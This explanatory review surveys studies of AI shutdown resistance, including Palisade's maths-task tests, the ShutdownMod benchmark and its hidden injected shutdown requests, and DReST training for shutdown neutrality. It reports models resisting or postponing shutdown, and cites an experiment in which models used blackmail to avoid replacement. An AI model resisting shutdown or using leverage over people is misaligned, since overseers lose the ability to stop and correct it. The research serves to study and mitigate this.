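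Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), of Palisade Research, asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, each model received a message that the next use of the command would shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

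An instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate of shutdown resistance to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the instruction added that the model should allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction stated that shutdown had priority over every other instruction.

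Schlatter and colleagues conjecture that developers inadvertently reward models more for getting past obstacles than for following instructions exactly. This fits the calculation for failed commands, but the test can't confirm it. The models received no reward during the test and their weights didn't change, so the results show how the models behave after training but not which part of training caused that behavior.

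Thorstad adds that this is one study of one task, in which continuing did no significant harm. Most of the resistance that occurred despite an instruction to comply came from one of the thirteen models.

### The dispute over ambiguous instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, propose a simpler explanation: the user has asked the model both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that prevents it from finishing, without saying which matters more. They built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on it 1,000 times under each set of instructions.

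| Instructions and timing | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown may come and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after it is wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model submits its answers | 100% |

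With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of about 500 runs. A model that never resists in 1,000 runs could still have a true resistance rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, or up to 0.6 per cent if there were only 500 runs.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately took the step that triggered the shutdown. They counted trying to submit answers early or save results as non-compliance, so Gemini's 7 per cent compliance doesn't mean that it sabotaged the other 93 per cent of shutdowns. For the same reason, the figures aren't comparable with those of Schlatter and colleagues.

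The written reasoning also suggests that the test confused the model. In a third of the non-compliant runs without a warning, Gemini's reasoning mentioned the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. With the warning, non-compliance was rarer, but the reasoning mentioned this possibility in 89 per cent of the non-compliant runs.

Palisade Research found that its own clarified instructions didn't always stop the resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's instructions in their test and confirmed that these worked less well than the ones they had written themselves. They conclude that the models' behaviour depends so heavily on wording that this test provides little evidence for or against a wish to survive.

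The last two rows of the table are evidence against imitated self-preservation as the main cause. A model that acted like a frightened character in a story should have resisted more when it read that it would be wiped, and should also have resisted after finishing its work. But once the model has submitted its answers, a shutdown can't reduce its score, so H equals G and the incentive to resist disappears. Both persistence and learning from interruptions therefore predict the result.

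Ambiguity explains when models resist, but not why they so often resolve the conflict in favour of the task. Training that rewards finished work could be the reason, so the conjecture of Schlatter and colleagues is compatible with the reply.

In the comments on the post, one commenter argues that models will keep finding reasons to prevent shutdown as long as staying on helps with their task, and that developers can't forbid every such action in the instructions. One of the post's authors replies that users can add a rule to override a goal given in the instructions, which makes such a goal much less worrying than one a model carries from task to task. They disagree about whether such rules will keep working as models take on longer tasks. The commenter expects training on long tasks to strengthen the reasoning that leads models to prevent shutdown, while the author expects more capable models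 to understand the rules better.

Another commenter cites an Anthropic experiment that imitation explains better. Most models still used blackmail to avoid being replaced, even when they had no explicit goal and the replacement would have the same priorities. In some cases, the models simply wrote in their reasoning that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the set-up. The models may have recognized a familiar kind of story, so they might not behave the same way in ordinary work.

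### Shutdown requests during ordinary work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven newer models in less artificial situations. They took records of agents fixing software bugs, working at a command line or helping real developers, and cut each record off partway through. They then inserted one of six shutdown requests to see whether the model would stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. Testing the seven models on 150 tasks, with six requests and ten cut-off points, took 63,000 tests.

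The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of the bug-fixing tests, 3.6 per cent of the command-line tests and 1.4 per cent of the tests with developers' sessions. Biyani and colleagues also ran the first two sets of tests without the signature check. In a third experiment, they hid shutdown requests in the data that an agent reads while it works. An agent should ignore these requests because anybody could have written them. The table gives the results for command-line tasks.

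| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

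Much apparent resistance may therefore be doubt about who sent the request. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the requests it couldn't check and none of those it could check. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with nearly all genuine requests but also stopped for most of the hidden ones.

Some models carried on after the check had confirmed the request, so doubt doesn't fully explain non-compliance. This was true of 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses in developers' sessions. A second model sorted the stated reasons for non-compliance and classed 12 to 26 per cent, depending on the setting, as putting the task first. In the bug-fixing tests, another 14 per cent cited work that was nearly finished, and non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent early in the record to 1.2 per cent at the end. Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons don't establish what caused a response. Half the non-compliant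 responses in the bug-fixing tests gave no reason.

In all three settings, the models resisted least when the request stated that the requesting team had cancelled the task. Persistence would explain this, since finishing a cancelled task achieves nothing. But without the signature check, the models resisted even less when the order was attributed to a human overseer, so authority matters as well.

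Without the check, models resisted most when a message said that they had used 95 per cent of their token budget and had to stop at once. They ignored it in 21 per cent of bug-fixing tests and 31 per cent of command-line tests. In one response, Kimi K3 treated the order as a reason to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. Of the six requests, this one is most like the token limits in training, where a model earns reward by finishing in time. The models may have ignored the message because of a habit learned from those limits, or they may simply have read it as a deadline.

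### Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning

Tests on finished models can't separate these causes, because every stage of training has already affected the models. Researchers could instead give the same tests to one model before and after reinforcement learning. Comparing models from different developers is less informative, since they also differ in size, training text and fine-tuning.

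*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals, which are intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, that help achieve many final goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, contains 76 written scenarios in six categories, including evading shutdown, hiding unwanted behaviour and deception. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) groups the study with others as "singular, often qualitative observations". The benchmark measures what a model writes about a scenario, which may differ from what it would do as an agent.

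Alparslan and colleagues applied this benchmark to 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think. Its developers had fine-tuned it on examples, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The study used GPT-4o to judge whether each response showed the instrumental behaviour being tested.

| Version of the model | Scenarios with instrumental behaviour |
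|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on examples | 25.0% |
| After training on pairs of answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The model showed the behaviour in a quarter of the scenarios before it had any reinforcement learning of its own. Imitation is the obvious explanation, though fine-tuning examples can include text from other models already trained by reinforcement learning.

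Alparslan and colleagues emphasize that the behaviour became more common up to step 200 and less common afterwards. Most of the rise happened before reinforcement learning began, and the 8-point increase after that represents six scenarios. The value at step 200 is also the highest of 13 intermediate values, so chance may have contributed. The fall is clearer. Between fine-tuning on examples and the final version, the behaviour disappeared in 13 scenarios and appeared in three. If both changes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. The paper's abstract and results section give different p-values for the fall, but all are below 0.05. A larger model from the same family showed a similar drop, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent.

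In this case, reinforcement learning on checkable answers didn't make a model more likely to write about evading control. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a model has little reason to acquire resources or preserve itself when it is rewarded for correct answers to maths and coding problems.

The study has several weaknesses. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 69 per cent of responses on average and on 55 per cent at the peak. The researchers also limited responses to 1,024 tokens. If reinforcement learning made the model's reasoning longer, later versions may have run out of tokens before describing any plan, which would lower their scores. Only one of the six categories concerns shutdown, so the overall rate could fall without any change in that category.

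To test whether interruptions themselves teach avoidance, researchers would have to vary them in training. They could train copies of one model on the same tasks, some without interruptions, some with interruptions at random moments, and some with interruptions the model could prevent. In half the copies with preventable interruptions, an interrupted run would earn 0, and in the other half, as much as a finished one. If only the copies that lost reward to preventable interruptions later resisted an unfamiliar kind of shutdown, the interruptions would have caused the resistance. If all copies resisted equally, persistence or imitation would be a more likely cause. No such experiment on language models seems to have been published.

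### A reward for neutrality about episode length

Whatever causes a model to prefer staying on, a developer could try to train that preference out. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents with preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. Such an agent prefers good work to bad work over the same period, but it has no preference between a short period and a long one, and picks between them at random.

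Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent never gives up points to change the probability of an early shutdown. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of an early shutdown, and the agent scores 10 points if it happens and 100 if it doesn't. The agent can give up 1 point to reduce the chance to 10 per cent. An agent that maximizes its expected score does so, because its expected score rises from 55 to 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 99 = 90. A neutral agent ignores the probabilities and compares 10 + 100 with 9 + 99, so it doesn't give up the point.

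Thornley and colleagues train agents towards this with a rule called discounted reward for same-length trajectories (DReST). The agent goes through a series of identical short episodes, in which it can press a button to delay the shutdown. In episode i, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

N is the number of earlier episodes in the series that had the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most the agent could collect in an episode of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1, such as 0.9.

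For example, the agent might be able to reach a coin worth 2 in a short episode or a coin worth 4 in a long one. Dividing by m gives a reward of 1 in either case, so being shut down early doesn't reduce the agent's reward. This resembles Armstrong's compensation for interrupted runs. If the agent chooses a long episode and takes the smaller coin, its reward is only 2/4 = 0.5, so it still has a reason to do the task well.

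The power of λ discourages repetition. It equals 1 in the first episode. In the second, it is 0.9^(1/2), about 0.95, if the agent chooses the same length again, and 0.9^(−1/2), about 1.05, if it switches. The table shows the expected total over 32 episodes for an agent that always takes the best coin.

| Share of long episodes | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| 100% | 15.9 |
| 90% | 22.9 |
| 70% | 30.6 |
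| 50% | 32.7 |

The agent must not know which episode it is in. If it could count episodes, it could choose 16 short ones followed by 16 long ones and earn 36.9 without randomizing.

Thornley and colleagues state a theorem that the best policy chooses all episode lengths equally often and collects as much as possible at each. The formula appears to contradict this for long series of episodes. Over 64 episodes, the number they used in training, an even split earns 66.9, but choosing the long episode 70 per cent of the time earns 67.6. An update that credits each choice only with the reward from its own episode would still push the agent towards an even split.

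Thornley and colleagues trained agents with a tabular version of REINFORCE. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of episode length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often. Agents with an ordinary reward pressed the delay button almost every time and had an average neutrality of 0.20, while DReST agents split their choices almost evenly and averaged 0.99. The DReST agents collected 90 per cent of the coin value available for their chosen lengths, compared with 94 per cent for the ordinary agents. In a further test that did not divide the reward by m, the maximum coin value available for the chosen length, neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other, so the designer needs only a rough value for m.

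*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. In grids not used in training, agents trained with A2C and PPO had a neutrality of about 0.75. In the same grids, they collected 11 to 18 per cent more of the available coin value than agents with the ordinary reward, possibly because random choices reduced overfitting.

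The language models' training prompts described a task and listed four options: the best and worst short trajectories and the best and worst long ones. *Towards shutdownable agents*, a later write-up of the work, covers Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before training, Qwen gave the long trajectories a probability of 99.5 per cent and Llama gave them 79 per cent. After training, both models gave them a probability within 2 percentage points of 50 per cent on new kinds of tasks, and almost never chose the worse option of either length.

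The researchers then gave the models 500 prompts of a type not used in training, with choices like the one above between 55 and 90 points.

| Result on the new prompts | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts where paying is the most likely choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

Unlike the shutdown tests, this experiment compares models before and after training. It shows that training on episode length can change how a model treats unfamiliar choices about shutdown, but not where the original preference came from. After training, the models still gave a substantial probability to paying. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every episode length, so it had partly learned to avoid influencing shutdown at all.

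*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that neutrality wastes opportunities. In the example with two coins, a neutral agent collects 3 points on average when it could always collect 4. If the larger coin were worth 100, it would average 51 instead of 100. Thornley and colleagues expect the loss to be smaller in practice, because a deployed agent's choices seldom determine exactly when it is shut down. When the time of shutdown is uncertain, a neutral agent can work towards its goal as if it had no influence over that time. They haven't yet tested this.

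The method also doesn't stop an agent from creating other agents that lack its neutrality. Asked about this, one of the researchers concedes that POST alone offers no guarantee, but expects that exact copies would be neutral too and that a neutral agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide what it was doing.

Both language models were small, and they chose from lists of options instead of carrying out tasks. The researchers read the probability of each option directly, so the models could not reason before answering. The researchers plan to try the method on agents in more realistic environments, including Terminal-Bench. Qwen 3.8 27B ignored nearly half of the unverified shutdown requests in command-line tasks taken from Terminal-Bench.
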